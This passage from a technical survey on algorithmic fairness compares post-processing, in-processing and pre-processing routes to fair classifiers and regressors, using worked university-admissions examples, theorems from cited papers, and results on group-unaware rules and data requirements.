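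When scores take many values, each cutoff puts a group at a different point on the plane. As the cutoff falls from 1 to 0, the point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the group's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve). A pair of cutoffs satisfies equalized odds only if it puts both groups at the same point, so their curves must meet there. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the rule rejects everyone or admits everyone.

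Hardt and colleagues therefore allow random cutoffs. The rule needs at most two cutoffs per group. It rejects applicants below the lower cutoff, admits those above the upper one, and admits those in between with a fixed probability. This lets the rule reach every point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal. The best fair rule lies on the upper-left edge of the area that all the groups share, so at each false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve limits the true positive rate for every group. A university that wants a more accurate fair rule has to improve its predictions for that group.

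In the exam example, the university doesn't need random cutoffs because the two curves are identical. It also doesn't need them under equal opportunity when the curves are continuous, because it can always find two cutoffs with the same true positive rate.

An estimated score can be corrected into a nearly optimal fair rule if it is close to the Bayes-optimal score. Hardt and colleagues measure closeness by d, the largest difference between the shares of people the two scores place above the same cutoff, over all cutoffs and all combinations of group and outcome. For losses between 0 and 1, correcting the estimated score gives an expected loss at most $2\sqrt2\,d$ above that of the best fair rule, so a d of 0.01 adds less than 0.03. If we treat the finished label in the exam example as a score, d is 1, and the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

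### Label correction as constrained fitting with extra conditions

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, explain exactly what a label correction gives up. Their Theorem 7 compares the pairs of true and false positive rates that each route can reach under equalized odds. The pairs available to label correction are the same as those available to constrained fitting with an additional set of conditions:

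$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y_{\text{new}}=1\mid S=s,\hat Y=\hat y,Y=0)=\mathbb{P}(\hat Y_{\text{new}}=1\mid S=s,\hat Y=\hat y,Y=1)$$

for every group s and every original label ŷ. In words, among applicants with the same type of school and the same original label, the new rule must admit those who would fail at the same rate as those who would pass.

A label correction must meet this condition because it cannot distinguish between such applicants. Constrained fitting can use the rest of the form to tell them apart. In the exam example, all private-school applicants have the label "yes", and the exam rule admits 80% of those who would pass the test but only 20% of those who would fail. That violates the extra condition, so no label correction can reproduce the rule.

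Adding conditions to a minimization problem cannot lower the minimum. Label correction therefore cannot achieve a lower loss than constrained fitting if both use the same loss and fairness condition, constrained fitting allows any predictor, and the university can solve both problems exactly.

This is consistent with the proof by Hardt and colleagues that correcting the Bayes-optimal score gives the best fair rule, because the extra conditions do not make the best rule any worse when the true probability takes the place of the label. Among private-school applicants with a 70% chance of passing, for example, nothing on the form can help predict who will pass, since otherwise their chances would differ. Any rule based on the form therefore admits the same share of those in this group who would pass as of those who would fail. The best constrained fit meets the extra conditions automatically,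 and a score correction can match it.

Tang and Zhang call the two results complementary. They are less careful in their abstract, where they present in-processing as having an advantage over post-processing in general. When the score is estimated, the conditions matter to the extent that the form contains information about the outcome that the score has missed.

Their Theorem 6 also needs a stronger assumption. The theorem states that if a label is informative about the outcome, some correction of it satisfies equalized odds and is still informative. The exam example is a counterexample, because the original label is right for 90% of students but every fair correction is uninformative. The conclusion holds if the label is informative within each group, because both parallelograms then have some width and they overlap on both sides of the diagonal.

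### One optimal classifier, three algorithms

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are simpler, because the optimal group-aware rule has one cutoff per group and needs no randomness when probabilities vary continuously. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban derive these cutoffs in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests. For demographic parity between groups 0 and 1, the rule admits an applicant if the probability of passing exceeds

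$$c_1=\frac12+\frac{t}{2p_1}\quad\text{in group 1,}\qquad c_0=\frac12-\frac{t}{2p_0}\quad\text{in group 0,}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the groups' shares of the population, and t is the number closest to zero that brings the difference in admission rates down to the permitted level. (Their Corollary 4.3 prints $p_a$ instead of $2p_a$. This does no harm in practice, because the algorithms search for t anyway.)

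The formula follows from balancing the errors added in each group. Admitting someone with probability η of passing, instead of rejecting that person, changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. If group 0 has the lower admission rate, the university has to lower group 0's cutoff or raise group 1's. Raising group 0's admission rate slightly adds $p_0(1-2c_0)$ errors per unit of change, and lowering group 1's adds $p_1(2c_1-1)$. The factors $p_0$ and $p_1$ appear because a given change in rate affects more people in a larger group. At the optimum the two quantities are equal, since otherwise the university could reduce errors by shifting more of the adjustment to the group where it adds fewer. Setting both equal to t gives the two cutoffs.

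Suppose 80% of applicants come from public schools and the rest from private schools. The public-school applicants' probabilities of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, and the private-school applicants' from 0.2 to 1. A cutoff of 0.5 admits 37.5% of the public-school applicants and 62.5% of the private-school ones. The cutoffs that achieve demographic parity with the fewest errors are 0.46 for public schools and 0.66 for private ones, which admit 42.5% of each group. The private-school cutoff moves four times as far because that group is a quarter the size of the other. The error rate rises from 28.75% to 29.55%. Moving both cutoffs by the same distance, to 0.4 and 0.6, would also equalize the admission rates but would raise the error rate to 30%.

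Closing only half of the gap in admission rates would add 0.2 points, a quarter of what closing the whole gap would add, as in the regression examples. The ratio is exactly a quarter because the probabilities are evenly spread. More generally, Zeng and colleagues prove that when the gap is reduced in equal steps, each step lowers accuracy at least as much as the one before.

For equal opportunity, the cutoffs are $p_{1,1}/(2p_{1,1}-t)$ in group 1 and $p_{0,1}/(2p_{0,1}+t)$ in group 0, where $p_{s,1}$ is the share of the population that belongs to group s and would pass.

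The three algorithms of Zeng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, all aim at this classifier. With the demographic parity cutoffs of 0.46 and 0.66, they work as follows:

- **Post-processing.** The university estimates each applicant's probability of passing with any standard method and then applies the two cutoffs. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes this method under the name FairBayes.
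- **In-processing.** The university trains a classifier with different costs for different errors. For private schools, a wrong admission costs 0.66 and a wrong rejection 0.34. Admitting someone with probability η then has an expected cost of 0.66(1 − η), compared with 0.34η for rejection, so admission is cheaper exactly when η exceeds 0.66. For public schools, the costs are 0.46 and 0.54.
- **Pre-processing.** The university resamples its past records, keeping private-school students who passed and those who failed in proportion to 0.34 and 0.66. An applicant whose true probability is 0.66 then looks like an even bet, so an ordinary classifier with a cutoff of one half makes the fair decision.

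The theorem that the three methods agree assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Zeng and colleagues also tested them in a simulation with 10,000 training records and 5,000 test records, using logistic regression throughout. With full demographic parity as the target, all three had an accuracy of 72.2%, compared with a theoretical optimum of 72.7%, and left an average gap of 1.3 percentage points in admission rates. When a gap of 10 points was allowed, accuracy was 73.5% for resampling and 73.6% for the other two, which matched the optimum. The simulation's design made agreement more likely, because the optimal rule was linear in the features and logistic regression could represent it.

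The algorithms differ more in the work they require. Post-processing fits the probabilities once and then searches for a single number, t. The other two must train a new classifier for each value of t, although Zeng and colleagues shorten this by adjusting t during training.

For equalized odds, they again give a rule with one cutoff per group, and they state in Theorem 4.7 that it is optimal for any positive tolerance. This cannot be true in general. Such a rule places each group on its own ROC curve. If one curve lies well above the other and the tolerance is small, the groups' error rates can be close enough only near the ends of the curves, where the rule admits almost everyone or almost no one. The random cutoffs of Hardt and colleagues do better in that case.

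### More than two classes

A university might assign students to a basic, standard or advanced course instead of admitting or rejecting them. Let $\eta_i$ be the probability that course i is the right one for a student. Without a fairness condition, the most accurate rule picks the course with the highest $\eta_i$. Under demographic parity, the share of students assigned to any given course must be the same in every group.

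*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) shows that the optimal fair rule still starts from these probabilities. It adds a group-specific bonus or penalty to each course's probability and picks the course with the highest total. For example, a public-school student with probabilities of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34 would normally be assigned to the standard course. If public-school students get a bonus of 0.05 for the advanced course, the last number rises to 0.39 and the student is assigned to that course instead. With two classes, this rule amounts to the shifted cutoffs above.

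Solving a linear program gives the optimal bonuses. The proof assumes that ties for the highest total almost never occur, and a small random change to the scores can ensure this. Under equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the true outcome as well as the group. The outcome is unknown at prediction time, so the rule uses a probability for each combination of group and outcome.

Xian and Zhao also distinguish their method from methods that output fair scores, such as those of Alghamdi and colleagues and Ţifrea and colleagues. Those methods minimize the divergence between old and new scores, which may not lead to the most accurate decisions.

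Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, drop the assumption about ties and aim both routes at the same rule. They work with group-unaware predictors, for which the adjustment depends on how likely each group is given the rest of the form. Under demographic parity, the total for class i is

$$\beta_i(x)=\eta_i(x)+\sum_{s}\lambda_{i,s}\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=s\mid X=x)}{\mathbb{P}(S=s)}\right),$$

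where the numbers $\lambda_{i,s}$ control the size of the adjustment. If the form reveals nothing about the group, the fraction equals 1 and the adjustment disappears.

When several classes tie for the highest total, the optimal rule may have to choose among them at random. To get a single formula, Zhang and colleagues add a small reward for spreading probability across the classes. The rule then chooses class i with probability proportional to $e^{\beta_i/\tau}$, where $\beta_i$ is the total for that class. When τ is small, the rule almost always picks the class with the highest total unless the totals are very close. With m classes, this smoothing adds at most $\tau\log m$ to the error rate, or about 1.4 percentage points for four classes and τ = 0.01.

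Their post-processing algorithm estimates the class and group probabilities and inserts them into the formula. It finds the λ values by minimizing a convex function, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Their in-processing algorithm trains a model on a weighted log loss. The weights depend on λ, the student's group and the correct class, and the algorithm adjusts λ during training. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimizing this loss at a given λ leads to the same decisions as the formula.

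Zhang and colleagues conclude that both algorithms converge to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but the two guarantees use different benchmarks. The in-processing bound is relative to the best fair classifier that the chosen type of model can represent. The post-processing bound depends on how accurately the class and group probabilities are estimated. The two benchmarks coincide only if the model can represent the optimal rule.

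### Training a classifier under the constraint

The in-processing algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is a version of the *reductions method*, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and others introduced for two-class problems in 2018. *Fair Regression*, discussed above, applies the same idea to numerical predictions. The method looks for a solution to

$$\min_h\max_\lambda\;R(h)+\sum_k\lambda_kD_k(h)-\xi\sum_k|\lambda_k| ,$$

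where $R(h)$ is the error rate of classifier h, $D_k(h)$ is the amount by which it violates fairness condition k, and ξ is the permitted violation.

As in regression, the method alternates between refitting the classifier and raising the penalties on violated conditions. We can think of this as a game in which one player chooses the classifier h and the other chooses the penalties λ. After many rounds, the average of the classifiers comes close to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Part of the remaining gap depends on how well each training step fits the classifier, and the rest halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

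For demographic parity between two groups, the equilibrium λ is the t in the cutoff formula. The reductions method therefore finds, by repeated training, the same number that Zeng and colleagues find by searching over cutoffs.

The exam example shows why the method returns several classifiers. Suppose we minimize the error rate plus λ times the sum of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. Copying the type of school gives 0.1 + 2λ, because both gaps are 1. Copying the exam result gives 0.2, because both gaps are 0. The best classifier copies the type of school when λ is below 0.05 and the exam result when λ is above it. No value of λ singles out a classifier in between. The university can halve both gaps by applying each rule to a random half of applicants, which gives an error rate of 0.15.

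Many in-processing methods add a penalty to the training loss instead of playing this game. A small change in a model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so a penalty on the decisions gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Developers therefore use smoother substitutes. Some methods estimate the share of scores above the cutoff with a smooth curve. Tang and Zhang penalize a measure of statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome. In *adversarial training*, a second model is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. Zeng and colleagues warn that such training can be unstable.

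A model that minimizes a substitute objective may not be the best fair classifier. The theorem that constrained fitting is at least as good as label correction assumes an exact solution, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained with a fairness penalty will do at least as well as one whose predicted labels are corrected after training.

Minimizing hinge loss over linear predictors is an easy convex problem, but it becomes hard when the resulting decisions must satisfy equalized odds, by the result of Woodworth and colleagues mentioned earlier. In the worst case, it takes exponential time to find a predictor whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of the best fair linear one and whose error rates differ between groups by less than 1/8. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify that a large random system of parity conditions on yes-or-no variables has no solution.

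Their proof starts from a classification problem already known to be hard under this assumption and uses it as the data for one group. They then add a second group with only two kinds of people, chosen so that accurate predictions are easy. Equalized odds forces the classifier to be about as accurate in the hard group as in the easy one, so an efficient method for fair learning would also solve the hard problem.

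The result holds however the method works, even if it is allowed to return a randomized or nonlinear predictor, so it also applies to correcting a score afterwards. The correction itself takes little computing time, but in the worst case no efficient method can find a score good enough for the corrected classifier to come that close to the best fair linear one.

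## Restricted models and decisions made without the group label

A score from a very simple model may leave out information that a fair correction needs. When the university may not use the type of school in its decisions, even a perfect score does not contain enough information for that correction.

### A scorecard with one feature

In the exam example, the type of school matches the test result for 90% of students, and the exam result matches it for 80%. Rounding the probabilities to labels removed the information from the exam. Woodworth and colleagues show in Example 2 that a numerical score can lose this information too, even under squared loss, if the model is restricted.

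Suppose the university wants a linear scorecard with a single feature. Let S be 1 for a private school and 0 for a public one, and let X be 1 for a passed exam and 0 for a failed one. The outcome Y is 1 for a pass on the test and 0 for a fail.

| Predictor | Formula | Squared error | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorecard with one feature | 0.8S + 0.1 | 0.09 | No |
| Its best correction | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
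| Best fair scorecard with one feature | 0.6X + 0.2 | 0.16 | Yes |

The most accurate scorecard uses the type of school and ignores the exam. A correction based only on this score and the type of school cannot distinguish one private-school applicant from another, so under equalized odds it can do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone. Constrained fitting selects the exam from the start.

If the type of school has an error rate of ε and the exam has an error rate of 2ε, the three squared errors are ε − ε², 1/4 and 2ε − 4ε². At ε = 0.01 they are about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.02, so the correction is worst relative to the alternative when both features are very accurate.

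### Why ordinary linear models escape

A linear model with both features does not have this problem. Correcting it under equalized correlations gives the exam predictor in the last row of the table. The earlier example derived the same correction, but with the variables coded as 1 and −1.

At the optimum, the error of the two-feature model is uncorrelated with the exam result, because otherwise a small change in the exam's coefficient would reduce the squared error. The squared-loss identity then holds. Under the one-feature rule, that small change is not allowed, because the exam can be added only if the type of school is removed. The error of 0.8S + 0.1 is still correlated with the exam result, so the distance from this scorecard no longer measures lost accuracy. The fair scorecard 0.6X + 0.2 differs from it by 0.135 in mean square but adds only 0.07 to the squared error.

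A correction that can use the exam result does much better than one that can use only the score. The fair one-feature scorecard nearest to 0.8S + 0.1 is about 0.38X + 0.31, which has a squared error of 0.172. Most of the gap between 0.25 and 0.16 therefore comes from correcting without the exam result, and only a little from measuring closeness by the wrong distance.

Limits on the size of the coefficients can have the same effect. Woodworth and colleagues also consider linear models whose coefficients, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1/2 − 2ε, which is 0.3 here. The best such model, 0.3S + 0.35, again drops the exam, and its correction is again the constant 0.5. The fair model 0.3X + 0.35 has a squared error of 0.1825. (The paper gives the general formula as 1/16 + 3ε/2 + 3ε², which would give 0.2425, but the last plus sign should be a minus.) A limit on the sum of squared coefficients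 shrinks both coefficients but usually keeps both features in the score, so a correction can still recover the exam result.

### Whether large models come close enough

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be imposed while the model is being fitted. They accept that correcting a score afterward is optimal if the score minimizes squared loss without restrictions, but point out that nobody can learn such a score from finite data for every distribution.

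A one-feature scorecard is arguably an extreme case. A large neural network or collection of decision trees can represent almost any pattern, and with enough records its score may come close to the Bayes-optimal one. If it does, the bound of Hardt and colleagues guarantees that the corrected rule is close to the best fair rule.

This reply is plausible for large datasets, but a model's size does not show that it is correct. Developers often restrict large models too, by stopping training early or penalizing large weights, and a small group may have too few records for the model to learn its patterns.

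A university could test the claim on students whose records it kept out of the fitting. It would check whether the rest of the form still helps to predict the result among students with the same type of school and nearly the same score. It does in the one-feature example, where all private-school applicants have a score of 0.9 but their true chance is 97% or 69%, depending on the exam. A more direct test is to run both routes with larger and larger models and see whether the difference in accuracy disappears. That test needs a well-optimized constrained fit, since a poor one would make the difference look smaller than it is.

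### The best decision without the group label

Now suppose the university may use the type of school when fitting its rule but not when applying it. Let η(x) be the chance that an applicant with form x passes the test, and let p(x) be the chance that this applicant comes from a private school. The two groups are equal in size.

As in the group-aware case, admitting an applicant adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. It also affects the admission rates. Let g(x) be 1 if the rule admits form x and 0 if it does not. Since each group is half of the population, the private-school rate is $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,2p(X)]$ and the public-school rate is $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,2(1-p(X))]$. Demographic parity requires their difference to be zero. With a multiplier λ for this condition, the university maximizes

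$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g(X)\Big(2\eta(X)-1-\lambda\big(2p(X)-2(1-p(X))\big)\Big)\Big].$$

It can do this one form at a time by admitting an applicant exactly when the bracket is positive:

$$2\eta(x)-1>\lambda\big(2p(x)-2(1-p(x))\big).$$

This is the same as a cutoff of 1/2 + λ(2p(x) − 1) for the chance of passing. If the form reveals the type of school with certainty, the cutoffs are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ, as in the group-aware rule. Otherwise the cutoff varies with how much the form resembles those of private-school applicants.

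When λ = 0.2, two applicants with the same 60% chance of passing (η = 0.6) can get different decisions. An applicant with p = 0.8 faces a cutoff of 0.62 and is rejected, while one with p = 0.2 faces a cutoff of 0.38 and is accepted. A correction that uses only η has to treat them alike, so it cannot be optimal.

The loss can be large. Suppose there are four equally common forms:

| Form | Chance of passing | Chance of private school | No constraint | Best fair rule | Best fair rule that sees only the chance of passing |
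|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Error rate | | | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The unconstrained rule admits 90% of private-school applicants and 60% of public-school ones. The best fair rule rejects form A and admits half of each group. A correction that uses only η must treat A and B alike, so their effects on the gap cancel. To achieve parity, it must then admit C and D at the same rate, even though their chances of passing are 90% and 10%, and it can do no better than admit everyone.

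Post-processing and in-processing can still agree in this setting if they choose from the same predictors. The squared-loss identity holds with η(x) in place of f\*, so the best fair predictor is still the fair one nearest to η. But finding it requires correcting the function, because transforming the score is no longer enough. The correction can use p(x) or the whole form.

### Fair scores without the group label

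Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the optimum in general for two groups. They allow different costs for the two kinds of error. If a wrong admission costs y and a wrong rejection costs 1 − y, the best fair rule admits an applicant when

$$\eta(x)\ge y+\kappa\,\Delta(x),\qquad \Delta(x)\propto\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=1\mid X=x)}{\mathbb{P}(S=1)}-\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=2\mid X=x)}{\mathbb{P}(S=2)},$$

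where κ is the number that equalizes the admission rates. For equal groups and equal costs this is the rule above.

For numerical predictions, they prove that a single best fair predictor exists and depends on the form only through η(x) and Δ(x). The proof requires a condition that rules out ties, similar to the earlier condition for scores with a group label.

Suppose 100 applicants have a predicted result of 70 and forms with p = 0.8, so 80 come from private schools and 20 from public ones. Another 300 have a predicted result of 60 and forms with p = 0.4, so 120 come from private schools and 180 from public ones. Together they make up 200 applicants from each type of school, so if all 400 get the same prediction, it is equally common in both groups. Their average, 62.5, gives the smallest squared change. The prediction for the first form moves by 7.5 points and the second by only 2.5, because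 balancing the groups takes three times as many applicants with the second form as with the first. Forms that are equally common in both groups keep their original prediction.

The optimal predictor matches forms in this way across the whole population. Divol and Gaucher express the matching as a barycenter problem in which the cost of moving a prediction from η to y is (η − y)²/|Δ|. This reduces to the problem the barycenter formula solves when the form includes the group label, but no explicit formula is available without the label.

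#### Order within a group

With the group label, the best correction leaves the order of applicants within each type of school unchanged. Divol and Gaucher prove that this is impossible without the label if η itself violates demographic parity and no form reveals the group with certainty. Their result covers every fair predictor, not only the most accurate one. (It counts new ties as a change of order, so predicting the same number for everyone does not get around it.)

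Under the cutoffs above, for example, a private-school applicant with a 45% chance of passing gets in if their form has p = 0.2, while another with a 60% chance and p = 0.8 does not. For yes-or-no decisions, such reversals are absent only if the fair rule only adds to the unconstrained rule's admissions or only removes some of them.

#### One score for every cutoff

A university might want to compute a fair score once and choose its cutoff later. This works if the score can use the group label, because applying a cutoff of y to the best fair score gives the best fair decision for the costs y and 1 − y. Divol and Gaucher prove that without the label it works only if the best fair decisions are *nested*, meaning that raising y never admits anyone whom the rule rejected at a lower y.

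Nesting fails in one constructed case. At a low cutoff, the unconstrained rule admits too many people whose forms suggest they belong to one group, so the fair rule has to reject some of them. It rejects those with the highest predictions, because their forms suggest the group most strongly and rejecting them closes the gap with fewer rejections. At a higher cutoff, the admission rates are already equal, so the fair rule admits the people it rejected at the low cutoff, and no single score can produce both decisions.

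### Learning the correction from unlabeled forms

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) gives a four-step algorithm for this setting that also handles more than two groups.

1. The university uses past records to estimate η(x) and the probability of each group given the form. Any standard regression and classification methods will do.
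2. It restricts predictions to a grid, as Agarwal and colleagues do, and lets the predictor choose among the grid values at random. Demographic parity then becomes a list of linear conditions.
3. It adds the same kind of reward for randomness as the multi-class method of Zhang and colleagues. Under the best predictor, the probability of predicting the grid value z is then proportional to
$$\exp\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_s a_{z,s}\Big(1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=s\mid X=x)}{\mathbb{P}(S=s)}\Big)-(\eta(x)-z)^2\Big]\Big).$$
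4. It finds the adjustments $a_{z,s}$ by minimizing a smooth convex function, using one application form at a time. These forms need neither test results nor group labels.

When all adjustments are zero, the predictor almost always picks the grid value closest to η(x), so its predictions are accurate but unfair. As the algorithm runs, unfairness falls and squared error rises. A larger β reduces the randomness but makes the minimization harder.

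The gradient measures how far the predictor violates the fairness conditions, so its size matters more here than how close the function is to its minimum. Chzhen and his co-authors therefore use an optimization method designed to make gradients small. If the estimates from step 1 are exact, the remaining unfairness and the excess squared error both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of unlabeled forms, so quadrupling the number of forms roughly halves both.

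In the first step, a poor estimate of η reduces accuracy but does not affect the fairness guarantee, while a poor estimate of the group probabilities harms both. The method divides these probabilities by the group's share, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.2 for a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The group-aware barycenter correction does not have this weakness.

The experiments used data on law students' grades and on crime rates in US communities, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. They estimated η with linear regression and the group probabilities with logistic regression. In the published plots, the method performed at least as well as the in-processing reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, which took 13.5 hours to run. Charpentier and colleagues combine labeled and unlabeled data in a similar way for their weaker form of parity, and prove that the loss of accuracy caused by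 the grid shrinks to zero as the grid becomes finer.

### FRAPPÉ: an in-processing penalty on a correction

FRAPPÉ, the additive correction of Ţifrea and colleagues, does not estimate group probabilities. It trains the correction T, usually a much simpler model than the original f, by solving

$$\min_T\;\frac1n\sum_i d\big(f(x_i)+T(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,U(f+T).$$

As before, d is a distance between predictions, and U can be any fairness penalty designed for in-processing. For yes-or-no outcomes, FRAPPÉ adds T to the log-odds. It needs group labels only during training, to compute U.

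#### When it matches full retraining

Ţifrea and colleagues prove an exact match for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. For these models, the average loss with coefficients θ has the form

$$\hat R(\theta)=F(\theta)-\theta^\top\bar G,$$

where F is strictly convex and $\bar G$ summarizes the outcomes. At the unconstrained optimum $\hat\theta$ the gradient of the loss is zero, so $\nabla F(\hat\theta)=\bar G$. The Bregman divergence of F is then

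$$F(\theta)-F(\hat\theta)-\nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)=\hat R(\theta)-\hat R(\hat\theta).$$

The distance from the old model equals the loss that the change adds. Penalized correction and penalized fitting therefore minimize the same function, apart from a constant, for every penalty U and weight λ. This extends the finite-sample identity for least squares to logistic regression.

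The match can break when the coefficients are limited, because the gradient at the optimum may not be zero and the proof then fails for the same reason as in the one-feature scorecard. The proof also requires the correction to be as flexible as the original model, and d to be the right divergence, measured on the same records.

#### Results with neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, so Ţifrea and colleagues tested them. They used in-processing penalties for equal opportunity, demographic parity and equalized odds both to retrain a network and to train a correction to an already trained one. Even a linear correction to a three-layer network gave trade-offs between error and unfairness similar to those of full retraining. This supports the view that flexible models come close to the unrestricted case, although the datasets were tabular and modest in size.

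Correction was much faster than in-processing on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records. Tracing the whole trade-off took 85.4 minutes with one in-processing method and 113.4 minutes with another. The corrections took 11.7 and 14.8 minutes, including the time to train the original model.

FRAPPÉ also did well against corrections that use only the score and the group. With random forests as the original models, it reduced violations of equalized odds by between 32% and 53% compared with Alghamdi and colleagues' method, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. On Adult, among people of the same gender, the learned correction was strongly related to marital status and family relationship, both of which help predict income. A correction that uses only the score and the group cannot use such features separately.

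#### Formulas for partial fairness

In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) describe FRAPPÉ and the 2024 method of Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan as the state of the art for partial fairness without group labels. They point out that both methods search numerically for a good correction without characterizing the best one. For two groups, they derive the best predictor under a penalty on unfairness and use the result to build an algorithm, FAUST.

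If the penalty is a squared Wasserstein distance, each matched pair of forms moves part of the way to its common value. In the example with predictions of 70 and 60, Δ is 1.2 for the first form and −0.4 for the second. A penalty weight of 0.625 moves them halfway, to 66.25 and 61.25. Pairs with larger |Δ| move a larger share of the way, whereas with group labels everyone moves the same share.

Another penalty, the total variation distance, measures how many people receive predictions that have no match in the other group. Under this penalty, a pair's predictions are either fully equalized or left unchanged, and the pairs left unchanged are those where equalizing would reduce accuracy the most. Generali Lince and colleagues report that FAUST matches or outperforms the earlier methods on the law school and crime data.

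They also warn against the common shortcut of guessing each person's group from the form and using the guess in a group-aware correction. This generally fails to achieve demographic parity, and in their example it left much of the original gap. This may be one reason the barycenter methods left large differences between the groups in the experiments of Zuo and colleagues. The optimal rule uses the probability of each group instead of a guess. If a noisy record of the group is available, the university can treat it as one more item on the form. The rule then lies between the group-unaware and group-aware rules, depending on how reliable the record is.

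### Using the group without asking for it

Divol and Gaucher give two reasons to predict without the group label: the law may prohibit its direct use, known as *disparate treatment*, and the label may be unavailable. Ţifrea and colleagues give the example of a lender that would have to ask for people's ethnicity before predicting their credit score. They also consider inferring the attribute undesirable, because of ethical concerns and the harm biased data can cause.

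But the best group-unaware rule depends on p(x), which is an inference about the group. Divol and Gaucher therefore call it indirect disparate treatment, and warn that it can base predictions on features that are irrelevant to the outcome but reveal the group. FRAPPÉ has the same problem, even though it doesn't explicitly estimate the group. Ţifrea and colleagues expect its correction to correlate with the sensitive attribute because they train it to reduce differences between the groups.

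In-processing has no advantage on this point. A flexible model trained without the type of school, under an exact parity constraint, approaches the same optimal rule as the amount of data grows. The inference is then encoded in the model's weights, where it is harder to inspect than a separate estimate of p(x).

Leaving out the label also changes who benefits. In the admissions example, a public-school applicant who has a 60% chance of passing but whose form is typical of private schools faces a cutoff of 0.62 and is rejected. A group-aware rule would set a cutoff below 0.5 for every public-school applicant, so this one would be admitted.

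## How much data each route needs

Most results on when the two routes agree assume unlimited data. With limited data, either route leaves an error in accuracy and an error in fairness, and these two errors can shrink at different rates as the number of records grows.

### Rates and the two errors

A *convergence rate* describes how fast an error falls as the number of records $n$ grows. Suppose a university estimates the admission rate of private-school applicants from a random sample of them. The standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 applicants and 2.5 points with 400. This error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. Halving an error takes twice as much data at a rate of $n^{-1}$ and sixteen times as much at $n^{-1/4}$. Rates leave out constant factors, so they show how much more data a method needs to halve its error, but not how much it needs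 to reach a given error.

A method's worst-case error is its largest error over a stated class of distributions. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, and the *minimax rate* is how fast this error shrinks as the sample grows. A method that attains the minimax rate may still have a larger error than another method on easy data.

A fair predictor's error in accuracy is its distance from the best fair predictor. This excludes the accuracy lost by requiring fairness, which more data cannot recover. Its error in fairness is the gap between groups that remains in the whole population. A rule that treats the groups equally on past records will usually leave a small gap between them among next year's applicants.

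Exact equality may be impossible on the records. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which one group has two people with a given outcome and the other has three. The share admitted can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the shares match only if the rule admits all five people or none.

Theorems about finite data therefore allow some unfairness and describe how fast it shrinks as the sample grows. *Minimax Optimal Fair Regression under Linear Model*, by Fukuchi and Sakuma, requires it to fall at a chosen rate with a chosen probability, while other work only requires it to vanish eventually.

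### Regression under demographic parity

When the predictor can use the group label, the best fair predictor applies a *transport map* to each ordinary prediction. The map takes a score in one group to the fair score at the same rank, which is given by the barycenter formula. A correction therefore has to learn an ordinary regression and one map per group. In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Kazuto Fukuchi proves that the total error is at most on the order of the sum of the regression error and the error in the maps.

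Let $\mathcal E_n$ be the minimax squared error of ordinary regression in one group with n records. Let $\bar{\mathcal E}_n$ be the minimax squared distance from the best fair predictor, among all methods that become fair as the data grow. Fukuchi's Theorem 2 states that

$$\mathcal E_n\;\le\;\bar{\mathcal E}_n\;\le\;C\left(L^2\sum_s w_s\,\mathcal E_{n_s}+\Big(\frac{\tilde n}{\log\tilde n}\Big)^{-a/(a+b)}\right).$$

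Here $n_s$ is the number of records from group s, $w_s$ is the group's weight in the average error, $\tilde n$ is the smallest value of $n_s/w_s$, and C is a constant. L limits how steep the maps can be. The last term is the error in the maps. It falls faster when simple curves approximate the maps well (large a) and when there are fewer candidate maps (small b).

The lower bound comes from the case where the groups are identical, so the best ordinary predictor is already fair. A fair method with an error below $\mathcal E_n$ would then be an ordinary regression method that beats the best possible one, which is impossible.

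For the upper bound, Fukuchi gives an algorithm that splits the records into two halves:

1. The university fits an ordinary regression in each group on the first half, using a method that attains the minimax rate.
2. It scores the people in the second half with the fitted models and estimates the transport maps from those scores.
3. For a new applicant, it computes the score and applies the map for the applicant's group.

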